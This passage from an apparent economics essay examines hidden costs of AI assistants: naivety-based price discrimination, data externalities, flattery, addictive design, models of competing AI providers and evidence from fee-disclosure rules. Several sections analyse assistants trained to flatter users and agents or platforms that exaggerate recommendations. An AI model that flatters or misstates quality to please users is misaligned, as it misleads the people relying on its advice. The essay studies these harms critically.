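So far every user has seen the same offers. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, study what happens when firms can tell who is naive and adjust their prices. In their example, all of a bank's customers expect to overdraw by the same amount, but naive customers overdraw more by mistake. Suppose half the customers are naive and competition leaves banks with no profit. If banks can't tell customers apart, the paper's formulas give a benefit of $5.50 to each sophisticated customer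 and $3.50 to each naive one. If they can, they drop the overdraft fee for sophisticated customers and double it for naive ones, and the benefits fall to $5 and $3.

Sophisticated customers lose because naive ones no longer subsidize them. Naive customers gain from the end of the subsidy, but they lose more than that because the doubled fee deters them from useful overdrafts. The banks don't gain either, since they still make no profit.

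The result is different when the only waste comes from people avoiding a charge. In the earlier example of a subscription that costs $20 to supply, sophisticated users spent effort worth $4 to avoid a $10 charge. If every firm could identify sophisticated users, both groups would pay $20 in total. Naive users would pay $3 less than before, sophisticated users would be $3 worse off, and nobody would waste effort avoiding the charge. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that this kind of discrimination can raise or lower total welfare but never makes everyone better off.

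A firm can also profit from identifying naive customers when its rival can't, according to a result by the economist Johannes Johnen that Heidhues and Kőszegi describe in their 2018 survey. In the subscription example, the rival loses money if it charges less than $13, because it can't be sure of attracting only naive users. The informed firm can offer naive users a price just under $13, collect the $10 charge later and keep almost $3 on each of them, even though the two products are identical. Firms can learn which customers are naive by watching the ones they already have, so a long record of conversations could give an established assistant an advantage over a newcomer.

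Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that even the complexity of the words in a person's emails may be a sign of naivety. They also cite a finding that answers to two hypothetical questions in a household survey could help predict who took out the most overpriced loans. Conversations with an assistant could reveal much more, because people ask about things they don't understand. Someone who asks why a free trial charged their card evidently didn't expect it to renew, while someone who asks for a reminder to cancel before the trial ends is sophisticated about the charge.

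Heidhues and Kőszegi wrote before today's assistants existed, and they described direct evidence of such targeting as limited even in finance. Their evidence includes lenders who aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated groups. They also doubt that requiring firms to ask permission before using personal information would help. Naive users don't realise that a firm will use the information to exploit them, so they agree too easily, and the rule may move even more money from naive users to sophisticated ones.

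## Why data use and flattery differ from a hidden fee

A hidden $10 charge transfers $10 from the user to the company, and a user who learns about the charge knows how much it costs them. When an assistant flatters its users, or a company uses their conversations, the company may gain much less than the users lose, possibly without either side knowing how large the loss is.

### When users lose more than the company gains

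Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month to supply, and its flattery earns the company another $2 per user, perhaps because happy users stay subscribed for longer. The flattery also costs users an average of $5 a month through bad decisions. If users ignore this loss, competition pushes the price down to $18. They save $2 but lose $5, which leaves them $3 worse off than with an honest assistant at $20.

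Heidhues and Kőszegi describe such cases with a formula in which the firm gains a from each naive user, who loses a + k, where k is pure waste. Here a is $2 and k is $3. One of their examples is useless rustproofing on a new car, which the dealer spends money to apply but which helps nobody. Firms have no reason to avoid causing this waste, because naive users don't see the harm and, in this version of the model, sophisticated users escape it. If half the users are naive, the price falls by only $1, to $19, leaving naive users $4 worse off and sophisticated users $1 better off.

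An honest rival would have to charge at least $20. But when all users are exposed and the flattering assistant sells for $18, a user who knows about the $5 loss can see that its full cost is $23. The rival could charge $21.50, earning $1.50 per user and leaving the user $1.50 better off, so they would split the $3 that flattery wastes.

Flattery is harder to avoid than room service, so users who understood its harm would have a reason to leave, unlike the informed hotel guests who stayed with Hilton. Some data use is closer to the hotel case. If a practice has the same $2 gain and $5 loss but users can switch it off with $1 worth of trouble, an informed user's total is $19, including the trouble, and that user has no reason to choose the honest rival at $20.

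The rival also has to convince users that flattery is costing them money and that its own assistant doesn't flatter. Suppose users see a 50 percent chance that flattery costs them $5 a month, and a 70 percent chance that the rival will keep its promise not to flatter. The promise is then worth $1.75 a month to them, but keeping it costs the rival $2.

A dishonest company could make the same promise, keep flattering users, and still make a profit at $19. If users can't tell the two companies apart, the honest one can't charge the $20 it needs. On a free plan, the company can't lower the price by $2, so users may lose the full $5 unless the company spends the extra income on a better service.

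### Why informed users may sell their data too cheaply

A woman who tells an assistant about a hereditary illness also reveals something about her brother. Economists call this a data externality, meaning that one person's data affects what a firm can infer about other people. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show that data externalities can lead people to give up their data for much less than their privacy is worth to them, even if they fully understand the consequences.

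Their simplest example has two users who are almost identical in every way that matters to a company. Once the first has sold her data, the company knows nearly everything about the second, who has little left to protect and will sell her own for almost nothing. The same is true in reverse, so the company can buy both users' data for close to zero.

The paper's formulas show how large the gap can be. Suppose each of two users would pay $10 to stop the company from learning everything about them, and that knowledge is worth $8 to the company. Each user's data are noisy, so they remove half of the company's uncertainty about that user. If the users have nothing in common, each wants at least $5 for data worth $4 to the company, so neither sells. This is the right outcome, because the users value their privacy more than the company values their data.

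If the users are identical, the first user's data also remove half of the uncertainty about the second. Adding the second user's own data raises this to only two-thirds, so selling costs the second user just $1.67 in extra lost privacy. The same is true of the first user. The company pays each user $1.67, but each loses $6.67 worth of privacy. The company gains $5.33 per user before paying, so the trade leaves the company and the two users with a combined loss of $1.33 per user.

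The users would do better if they both refused to sell. At a price of $1.67, neither would want to be the only seller, because a user who sells alone would lose privacy worth $5. Both refusing is therefore also stable, but the model assumes that the company can get the outcome it prefers. Acemoglu and colleagues also count a free service as payment for data.

Choi, Jeon and Kim reached a similar result in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (2019). In their model, a company needs consent to collect data and users know what they are agreeing to, yet the company still collects too much. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this model has identical users and a single platform. In their own model, users can differ, and a few people who care little about privacy can expose others who care a great deal. In one example, with ten people who have mild privacy concerns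 and ten who have stronger ones, even a fairly weak correlation between the two groups' data can make the data trade harmful on balance.

Competition between two platforms doesn't reliably solve the problem. It may raise the price of data, because similar people can split up between the platforms so each company learns less about them. But if a service is better when more people use it, splitting up also makes the service less valuable, and total welfare can be lower than under a monopoly. If people benefit enough from being on the same platform, the threat that they will all leave together can lead to the best outcome, although worse outcomes remain possible.

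That threat is probably weaker for assistants than for social networks, because people don't need their friends to use the same assistant. In the model, each person also joins only one platform, but people can tell several assistants the same things.

Other economists have argued that markets produce too little data sharing, because data improve services for everyone. Whether they are right depends on how many people value their privacy more than companies value the information, and on how much other people's data reveal about them. In the single-platform model, the outcome is efficient if nobody with strong privacy concerns resembles anyone else in the data.

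### Qualities that users cannot judge

Buyers can check some qualities before they buy, such as a plan's message limit, and others by using the product, such as how quickly an assistant answers. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third group, credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. For example, a patient who recovers after having an appendix removed may never know whether the operation was necessary.

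Darby and Karni recognised that the boundary is not always sharp, because some defects appear only after a long time. The café owner who signed a ruinous lease after an assistant praised the plan will eventually notice that the café is losing money. But a new competitor or a bad winter could also be the cause, and the owner doesn't know what a blunter assistant would have said. A subscriber who pays the same $10 charge every month has twelve chances a year to learn, while the café owner may have only one.

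Reputation can help protect customers when a service has credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after purchase. A driver who suspects a mechanic of unnecessary repairs can go elsewhere, so a mechanic with regular customers risks losing them. Flattery weakens this protection because a user who has just been praised has little reason to be suspicious.

More sellers can make matters worse when people judge by anecdote. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a model by the economist Ran Spiegler in which healers sell treatments that do nothing. Each patient hears one story about each healer and one about someone who went untreated, and takes each story as proof of what will happen. Suppose half of all patients recover with or without treatment. With one healer, a quarter of patients are willing to pay, because they hear that the treated person recovered and the untreated one didn't. With four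 healers the share rises to 47 percent, because at least one healer is more likely to have a success story. The healers also make a profit, since each has some patients who have heard a good story only about that healer.

Easier comparison doesn't necessarily help either. Heidhues and Kőszegi also cite a model by Gamp and Krähmer in which naive buyers think every firm sells good quality and buy from the first one they find, while sophisticated buyers keep looking. When searching becomes easier, competition reduces the profit on good products, so firms turn to exploiting naive buyers and bad products come to dominate the market. A website that compares assistants by price and speed could have a similar effect if it left out how much they flatter.

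### When users prefer the harmful feature

Flattery is pleasant, so some users may choose it even if they recognize it. Later experiments measure how many do. Two well-known models of the news business differ on how competition affects such a market.

In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers enjoy stories that confirm their beliefs. If all readers believe the same thing, competing newspapers slant their stories towards that belief, and competition only makes the papers cheaper. If readers disagree, two papers divide the market and slant in opposite directions, which also lets them avoid a price war. A single paper serving everyone would aim for the middle. Readers who buy both papers can still work out what happened, because the slants differ.

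This last protection may not work with assistants, because they can adapt their answers to each user. Two flattering assistants would both tell the café owner that the plan is excellent, and the owner might take their agreement as a sign that the plan is good.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro assume that readers want the truth but don't know which newspapers are accurate. Readers judge a newspaper partly by whether its stories sound plausible, so it can improve its reputation by telling them what they already believe.

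The same reasoning applies to advice. Suppose the café owner is 80 percent sure the plan is good, and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a mediocre adviser that is right 60 percent of the time. The owner should lower the chance that the assistant is an expert from 50 percent to 31 percent if it criticises the plan, and raise it to 59 percent if it praises the plan. A company with a mediocre assistant can therefore make it look better by training it to agree, even though the owner wants an honest opinion.

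In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this bias shrinks when readers are likely to learn the truth, and competition can help because one newspaper may expose another's mistakes. Their argument should apply well to questions whose answers users can soon check. A user who gets the wrong train time from an assistant finds out within hours, and a rival that gives the right one gains a reputation for accuracy. Users rarely find out so clearly whether an assistant was right about a business plan or a quarrel with a friend. Competition may therefore make assistants more accurate about train times without making them less flattering about business plans.

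Harmful features can also survive without bad intentions. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that under perfect competition, firms offer whatever customers think is best for them, among the products that cover the firms' costs. Firms don't need to understand customers' mistakes, as long as they find the most profitable product by whatever means. A company that adjusted its assistant based on users' ratings could therefore end up with a flattering one without anyone choosing flattery. Heidhues and Kőszegi also cite a result showing that the outcome can be the same when one profit-seeking firm competes with firms that only want to help customers but must break even.

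### When competition makes a service harder to put down

Some people know they will spend more time on a service than they would like. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model competition for such users. Each company offers a free service, earns money from the time users spend on it, and chooses how addictive to make it. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once a user has joined, each extra minute is more tempting. In one interpretation, a far-sighted self decides which services to join, and a short-sighted self then decides how long to stay. The far-sighted self foresees this, so the problem does not come from ignorance.

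Competition has two opposing effects. A company with rivals has to be more careful not to put people off joining, because they can use another service instead. But once people have joined several services, each company can gain by drawing their time away from the others.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much time people have. If they have little, a monopolist gets all of it anyway and has no reason to make its service addictive, whereas two rivals do because they compete for that time. If people have plenty, a monopolist makes its service as addictive as it can without driving them away, and competition leaves them better off. With the formulas that Ichihashi and Kim use for their graphs, a user with 0.6 units of time gets a net benefit of 0.15 from a monopolist but only 0.11 from two rivals, even with two services to enjoy. With 1.5 units of time, the user gets nothing from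 the monopolist and 0.02 from the rivals.

The harmful effect occurs only if people use more than one service. If each person could join only one, competing companies would not make their services addictive at all. Companies that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from the time people spend would not do so either.

Assistants may therefore behave differently on different plans. Longer chats give a company more chances to show ads to a free user, but they only add to its computing costs when the user pays a flat fee. The company may still want subscribers to form a habit so they renew.

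Ichihashi and Kim also find that companies can gain from a shared limit on addictiveness if making a service addictive is expensive enough. Each company spends money to take users' time from the others, and a limit would save them all some of that money. No company wants to stop on its own, because it would lose users' time to its rivals.

Heavy use is not always a sign of harm. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side. If the content never triggers the impulsive side, better quality increases both the time users spend and the benefit they get. In that case, a platform that maximises engagement by improving quality also does the best it can for its users. So a long conversation with an assistant could mean that the assistant is useful, hard to leave, or both.

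### Models of competing AI providers

Computer scientists have also begun to model competition between AI providers directly. The most optimistic result comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask when a choice of several assistants, each biased in its own way, can serve a user about as well as one that fully shares the user's goals.

Their example is a doctor who can consult assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each assistant favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If every drug maker has an assistant in the market, these biases cancel out when averaged, leaving only the doctor's own goal.

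The general condition is a mathematical version of this averaging. Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the benefit to provider i, with all benefits between 0 and 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the world

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

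The number ε measures how far the weighted average of the providers' goals is from the user's goals. No single provider's goals have to be close to the user's.

Suppose the user tests all the assistants, correctly identifies which gives the best results, and uses only that one. Collina and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome the user gets within 2ε of the benefit a perfectly aligned assistant would provide.

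The proof is by contradiction. If the user got less than this, any provider could win the user by copying the perfectly aligned assistant. In a stable outcome, no provider gains by doing so, so the weighted average of the providers' benefits doesn't rise either. But this average tracks the user's benefit to within ε both before and after the change, and the user would gain more than 2ε, so the average would have to rise, which is a contradiction.

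Two other versions let the user consult all the assistants. In one, a perfectly aligned assistant must be able to lead the user to the best action. In the other, the user reports honest beliefs but sometimes picks a slightly worse action, so the guarantee is weaker to allow for these mistakes and for information the conversations fail to convey.

The condition is more plausible for advertising than for engagement. Sponsors of rival meal kits want users to buy different things, so their influence may partly cancel out. But if every provider gains an extra 0.2 whenever the user keeps chatting, any weighted average contains the same 0.2, however many providers there are. The constant c can at best halve this error, to ε = 0.1, so the guarantee allows the user to lose as much as 0.2.

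Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages come close to a user's goals. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios, treated its scores as the user's views, and created 100 "providers" by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted combination had about half the error of the best single provider. In a similar test on films, with real viewers' average ratings as the target, the best weighted combination cut the error by more than 70 percent. A simple average did worse on films than the best single provider, so the choice of weights matters.

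These providers were all versions of one model with different instructions, so the tests are weak evidence about biases that come from companies' shared commercial interests. In separate simulations of markets with up to six providers, adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes users make the best use of each assistant and draw the right conclusions from what they learn. A user who mistakes flattery for good advice would choose the wrong assistant, and the argument that competition forces providers to improve would no longer hold.

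*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users have to learn whom to trust. In its model, a personal AI agent asks several platforms for recommendations, and each platform can exaggerate how well its item suits the user. If the agent believes these claims, one stable outcome is that every platform claims a perfect match. The agent then chooses at random, and the user may do worse than by staying with one familiar platform.

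The agent can protect the user by recording how much each platform exaggerated in the past and discounting its next claim. But it can check only the items the user tries, so each extra platform requires more interactions. In the simplest case, each platform always exaggerates by the same amount and one check reveals that amount. If n is the number of platforms and G is the average gain accurate descriptions would bring, n/G interactions are enough to guarantee that the user does at least as well as before. With 20 platforms and a gain of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 100 interactions.

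Before then, the user can lose a lot. Suppose the original platform's items are worth 0.6, one new platform's are worth 1, and 18 others' are worthless, but all 20 platforms claim their items are worth 1. Zheng and colleagues show that the user's average benefit over the first ten interactions is at most 0.16. In their experiments, checking past claims improved results in an artificial market. In a market based on Amazon data, it corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than with their original platform.

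Even this model is optimistic, because in it the agent learns the exact value of each item after the user tries it. An agent could learn this way whether recommended headphones were any good, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether praise for a café plan was deserved.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) removes the problem of trust by assuming that users always go to the platform whose model gives them the highest score. Platforms choose which model to offer from a shared pool. Competition can still lower the average score when a model is added to the pool. In one example, two platforms each offer a different model. Half the users get a score of 0.90 from the first model and the other half get 0.80 from the second, so the average is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84.

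The third model suits everyone well enough that neither platform wants to specialise. Wei and colleagues also show that a large majority can lead every platform to offer its favourite model. Suppose the majority scores its favourite at least 0.1 higher than any other model, and all other users score every model within 0.1 of it. If the majority makes up at least two-thirds of users, it is stable for every platform to offer that model. If most people liked a flattering assistant, those who wanted a blunt one might then find that no platform offered it. The scores measure how much users like what a model produces, so the paper's measure of welfare would count enjoyable flattery as a benefit.

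### Comparing the four hidden costs

Whether a rival's honest offer attracts users depends on what they can see and what others can check for them. Testers can measure flattery by giving an assistant the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the answers over many pairs. They would need access to a company's systems to check whether it has deleted a conversation. The table compares the four hidden costs of using an assistant.

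| Hidden cost | Can the company display it? | Can the user avoid it? | Does the user notice it after use? | Can anyone verify a promise to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected charges | Yes, as a price or a spending estimate | Usually, with a spending limit or a cheaper model | Yes, on the bill | Yes, the user can check the next bill |
| Use of conversation data | It can display the terms, but not the value of the lost privacy | Partly, through settings or by sharing less, though other people's data still reveal something | Rarely | Only someone with access to the company's systems |
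| Flattery | It could publish test scores, but not the cost to a particular user | Partly, by asking for criticism | Often late or never | Outside testers can, with many comparisons |
| Advertisers' influence on answers | It can label ads, but users can't see any effect on the answer itself | Usually, by choosing a plan without ads | Rarely | Only testers who can compare the same model with and without advertisers |

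## Evidence from markets with hidden fees and data collection

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, adding competitors does not help expose a hidden charge. In the model with a price floor, it does, unless users would be better off without the product. Economists have tested such predictions in laboratories, where people act as sellers for small sums of money, and in real markets where a website or a law changed what buyers could see.

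### Hidden charges in the laboratory

Normann and Wenzel (2019), in *Shrouding add-on information*, varied the number of sellers in a market. Each seller set the price of a base good and chose whether to take an action equivalent to hiding an add-on. Hiding and revealing were both stable outcomes under the rules, so theory alone couldn't predict which the sellers would reach. Sellers often hid the add-on in markets with two sellers, but not in markets with four.

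Part of this difference may arise simply because more sellers means more chances that one of them exposes the charge. If one seller is enough to expose it, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of doing so, the charge stays hidden 49 percent of the time with two sellers and 24 percent with four. In *Consumer myopia, competition and the incentives to unshroud add-on information*, Wenzel similarly finds that hiding becomes less common as the number of firms grows, although the pattern can be less regular if advertising the add-on costs money. He uses a variant of Gabaix and Laibson's model in which the effect of advertising an add-on depends on how many firms do it.

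Normann and Wenzel also let the same sellers meet repeatedly. The sellers didn't hide the add-on any more often, but pairs of sellers found it easier to keep the price of the base good high without an explicit agreement. A seller who was undercut could respond by exposing the add-on, which would hurt them both. This outcome is worse for buyers than the one in Gabaix and Laibson's model, where competition at least returns the hidden income to buyers through a lower visible price.

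The result for four sellers is mildly encouraging about simple money charges, since there are at least five well-known assistants. But the sellers in the laboratory had one fixed add-on to hide or reveal, whereas a company can invent a new charge after a rival exposes the old one.

Rasch, Thöne and Wenzel (2020), in *Drip pricing and its regulation*, studied fees that buyers cannot avoid. Drip pricing means advertising part of a price and revealing the rest later in the purchase. In the experiment, 216 students traded for twenty rounds in markets of two sellers and one buyer, with new partners each round. The product cost a seller 10 units of play money to supply and was worth 35 to the buyer, who had to buy from one of the two. Buyers saw both headline prices, picked a seller and then learned that seller's extra fee. They could pay 2 units to see the other seller's fee too before deciding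 which one to buy from.

The table compares these markets with one in which sellers had to quote a single full price. It gives the published averages, so the parts don't always add up exactly.

| Type of market | Headline price | Late fee | Full price | Buyers who chose the more expensive seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single full price | None | None | 15.37 | 0% |
| Late fee of up to 10 | 8.06 | 8.89 | 16.96 | 12.8% |
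| Late fee of up to 20 | −2.37 | 17.82 | 15.50 | 13.7% |
| Limit of 10 or 20, unknown to the buyer | 4.69 | 11.66 | 16.35 | 21% |

As the models predict, sellers competed on the headline price and hardly at all on the fee. When the fee limit was 10, they charged 9 or 10 in more than 85 percent of cases during the last ten rounds. Their headline price was 7.31 units below the price in the market without late fees, so buyers got back about four-fifths of the average fee through the lower price. Sellers kept the rest, and their profits were almost 40 percent higher. When the limit was 20, buyers got back nearly all of the fee, and the small remaining difference in the full price was not statistically significant.

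These buyers knew the largest fee a seller could charge, so they were not naive. Almost 40 percent of them paid to see the second fee at the start, but few still did by the end. Skipping it rarely cost them much, since both fees were usually near the limit and the lower headline price usually meant the lower total.

That shortcut worked less well when buyers didn't know each seller's limit. Sellers who could add up to 20 units in extra charges advertised lower headline prices than those who could add only 10, but their full prices were higher (17.21 units compared with 15.53). When one seller of each kind competed for the same buyer, the buyer chose the more expensive offer more than 35 percent of the time. A rule requiring sellers to advertise full prices would have reduced the profits of those with the high limit and left the others' profits about the same. People choosing an AI assistant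 are probably in a similar position, because they can't assume that every company adds the same standard charge.

The average headline price of −2.37 means sellers often paid buyers to choose them. Companies with free assistants can't easily pay their users, so the experiment does not show that users of a free plan would get back nearly all of a hidden charge.

### When shoppers see the fee

Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, sold iPods through online auctions in Taiwan and Ireland, varying the shipping charge and how prominently they displayed it. When the charge was hard to see, raising it increased the total the winner paid. For example, if a seller raises shipping from $5 to $15 and the winning bid falls by only $6, the seller gains $4. But when the shipping charge was low, sellers earned more by displaying it clearly.

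The auctions therefore give some support to both accounts of hidden costs. Some bidders seem to have ignored a charge they didn't see, as naive users do. Others may have feared that a hidden charge would be high, which would give a seller with cheap shipping a reason to disclose it, as in the story of the four assistants. An AI company with low extra charges may likewise gain from advertising them if enough customers are already suspicious.

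Shoppers can also change their minds when a fee appears. *To Buy or Not to Buy?* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 34,000 customers of a cinema's online shop. When the shop hid the surcharge for 3D films until checkout, customers picked those films more often but also abandoned more purchases after seeing the full price. The two effects cancelled out, so the cinema sold the same mix of tickets either way.

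Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, studied StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets. In 2015 the site showed some American visitors the full price from the start and others the fees only at checkout. Those who saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more and were about 14 percent more likely to complete a purchase. They also bought better seats, which accounted for at least 28 percent of the difference in revenue. Even experienced users spent more when the fees came late, so learning from earlier purchases did not fully protect them.

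The two experiments may have had different results because choosing took more work in one than in the other. A cinema customer can easily go back and pick the ordinary version of a film, but someone who has compared dozens of concert seats has to start again with the fees in mind. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites evidence that buyers tend to keep a choice they made on a low base price even after the full price appears.

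In both cases, buyers saw the fee before they paid. A customer who gives an agent a long task and pays by the token may see the cost only after the agent has used the tokens. That customer can be more careful next month but can't back out of this month's purchase. The cinema result therefore offers little reassurance unless the assistant estimates the cost before it starts.

StubHub is also the closest case here to Gabaix and Laibson's honest hotel. It had shown full prices since early 2014 while rivals kept adding fees at the end, and after the experiment it went back to showing fees late. The mechanism partly differed from the model's. Informed guests in the model booked with the rival because they could avoid its extras, but ticket buyers couldn't avoid the fees on either version of StubHub. They bought fewer and cheaper tickets when they saw the total up front.

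*Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a federal rule that has required American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to display total prices since May 2025. StubHub had earlier done this voluntarily but did not keep it up. Sellers can leave government charges and shipping out of the displayed total, but must disclose them before the customer agrees to pay. If every seller has to show its fees, none looks more expensive just for disclosing them.

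Shoppers may also get this information from someone other than the seller. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a digital shopping assistant displayed full prices. The assistant prevented most of the overpayment that fees disclosed late in the purchase would otherwise have caused among its users. AI assistants could do the same for hotels and concerts, but a company has less reason to design its assistant to look for charges in its own plans.

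### Limits on credit card fees

A company can still charge a fee after making it visible. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 went further than disclosure and limited several fees on American credit cards, including those for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) used data on 160 million accounts to measure the law's effects, comparing consumer cards, which it covered, with small-business cards, which it did not.

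The limits reduced the yearly cost of borrowing by 1.6 percent of the average balance, or $16 on a balance of $1,000. For people with credit scores below 660, the saving was more than 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that consumers saved $11.9 billion a year. They found no sign that banks made up for the lost fees by raising interest charges or lending less.

This fits the price-floor model, in which users keep the saving from a limit on fees, better than Gabaix and Laibson's. If competition had already returned all the fee income to users through better visible terms, the limit should have made those terms worse. But the floor may not be the whole explanation, because banks could have raised interest rates, which were well above zero, and apparently did not raise them enough to show up in the data. The comparison also assumes that the costs of consumer and small-business cards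 would have moved together without the law.

Sellers may recover more of their lost fee income where they can raise the visible price. In Huang and Xiao's car-rental simulation, higher daily rates recovered 55 percent (±31 percentage points) of the fee income that sellers lost because of renters' assistants. A limit on hidden charges might therefore help users of a free assistant more reliably than subscribers, whose monthly price can go up.

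The CARD Act also required monthly statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. Slightly more customers then paid the suggested amount, but Agarwal and colleagues detected no change in overall payments. The fee limits saved customers money whether or not they read their statements. Disclosure probably works better when it changes the price people compare before they buy, as it did on StubHub, than when it gives advice to people who already owe money.

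### Full prices for holiday rentals

Airbnb hosts can add a compulsory cleaning fee to the nightly rate. In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues found that when Airbnb made these fees more visible to people searching from the European Union, cleaning fees fell by 2 to 4 percent. Hosts who had never charged one raised their nightly prices by 5 to 6 percent.

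The second group could charge more because their competitors' fees were no longer hidden. Suppose one flat costs $100 a night plus $60 for cleaning, and a similar flat costs $120 a night with no fee. For a two-night stay, the first looks $20 a night cheaper but costs $130 a night. Once guests see full prices, the second host can charge $126 and still be cheaper. Hidden fees had therefore hurt hosts who didn't use them as well as guests, and some of the gain from transparency went to those hosts. A display rule for assistants could likewise let a company that had always included everything in its price charge a little more.

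California went further with AB 537, which took effect in July 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Text* summarises the law as banning room rates that leave out compulsory charges other than government taxes and fees. Before then, Skift (2024) reported, Americans on Airbnb first saw the nightly rate but could switch to a total that included all fees before taxes. That total took almost no effort to find, much like Hewlett-Packard's printing costs, so the law mainly changed what people saw by default.

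*Clearing the Fog* (Jin, Wagman and Xing, 2026) compared Airbnb listings in the Californian cities of San Diego and San Francisco with similar ones in Seattle and Chicago to study the law's effects. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Upfront rental prices changed competition as nightly rates rose in a study* that average daily rates in the Californian cities rose by 4.8 percent relative to the other two, and that guests there became more sensitive to price. Nordqvist also reports that listings that relied heavily on cleaning fees were more likely than others to leave the site.

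The mix of listings also changed, so the higher average doesn't mean that every host charged more. Better existing listings were more likely to stay, and new ones tended to have lower fees and lower quality. Using a model of how guests choose, Jin and colleagues estimated that guests gained on average even after allowing for higher prices, although the gains varied between neighbourhoods. The estimate depends on that model, and other events specific to the Californian cities could explain part of the changes.

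Gabaix and Laibson's model of compulsory surcharges can explain why the visible price rises after a fee disappears. It can't explain why guests gain, because every user in the model pays the same total whether or not firms hide the surcharge. Real listings differ in quality and in the size of their fees, so a guest who compares full prices can find a better deal. Hosts who relied on fees also left, which suggests that hiding fees had kept some weaker offers in business.

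An all-inclusive price is harder to state when the charge depends on use. Cleaning fees have a mild form of this problem. A $90 fee adds $90 a night to a one-night stay and $15 a night to a six-night stay, but Airbnb can calculate the total once the guest enters the dates. An AI company can also state the total for a monthly plan, but for an open-ended agent task it would have to estimate how much text the model will read and write. The rental evidence supports showing such an estimate before the task starts, though it doesn't show how accurate the estimate would be.

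### Privacy on social networks and in apps

Before AI assistants existed, social networks funded free services partly by using members' data. *The Privacy Jungle* (Bonneau and Preibusch, 2010) compared 45 of these networks on 260 criteria. The sites competed hard for new members and differed widely in how much data they demanded and how much control they offered. Yet they rarely used privacy as a selling point, treated it as a minor feature when they did, and did little to draw attention to their existing privacy controls. In their formal privacy policies, the sites often boasted about how well they protected members, but in legal language that most people would struggle to follow.

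Bonneau and Preibusch explain this with two audiences. A minority of people care strongly about privacy and may criticise a site in public, so the site gives them controls and a reassuring policy. Most others are willing to share data but may become cautious if something reminds them of the risks. A site that mentions privacy on its sign-up page could therefore attract fewer new members and collect less data, even if its practices were better than its rivals'. The site does best by offering good controls where most people won't notice them.

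Like the curse of debiasing, this gives an honest company a reason to stay quiet, but here the company can lose even if its users don't move to a rival, because they may sign up and share less. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the survey covers what sites displayed and doesn't measure how members would have reacted to a clearer message. The same effect may be even stronger for assistants. A user who reads a privacy warning may leave out the medical or financial details that would make an answer useful, and then conclude that the assistant isn't very good.

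Long policies inform users less well than a clear message does. Huang and Xiao cite research that tracked online shoppers and found that only 0.1 to 1 percent opened a licence agreement. A company can therefore publish all its data practices and still leave nearly everyone unaware of them.

Competition could still reduce data collection without anyone advertising privacy. In *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020) followed more than 1.5 million mobile apps over two years and recorded which permissions each app requested, such as access to location or contacts. Apps with more market power tended to ask for more data. This is evidence that competition affects data collection.

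It is a correlation, however. A popular app may have more features that need data, and a map app needs the user's location however many rivals it has. Permissions also show only what an app can reach on the phone. A count of permissions would miss the most sensitive information that assistants collect, such as details of a divorce or debts, because users type it into the chat and the assistant needs no permission to receive it.

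Apple tried a simpler form of disclosure. Since December 2020 it has required apps in its store to display a standard privacy label listing the kinds of data an app collects and whether the developer links them to the user's identity. *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2021) compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no label. After the labels appeared, the average iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by 14 percent relative to its Android version, and its revenue fell by 15 percent. The drop was larger for apps that collected more data and for apps that users could easily replace.

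These losses help explain why not all developers had volunteered such labels, since an app that labelled itself alone would have risked losing downloads to unlabelled rivals. They also show that a good number of people care about data collection when they can see it in a standard form before choosing. As with ticket fees, the change came from a rule that applied to everyone. Apple could impose it because developers need access to its store.

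The assistants' iPhone apps carry these labels too, but people who use an assistant in a web browser may never see one. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and the standard categories don't include how long a company keeps conversations. The same app serves customers on every plan, so its label can't show how data use differs between plans.

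## Hidden money charges in AI subscriptions and token billing

Customers who pay by the token learn what a request cost only after the model has generated its output, and they may never see most of that output.

### How a token bill adds up

Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. Most large companies hide this reasoning or show only a summary, but they charge for it at the same rate as the answer:

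bill = input tokens × input rate + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output rate

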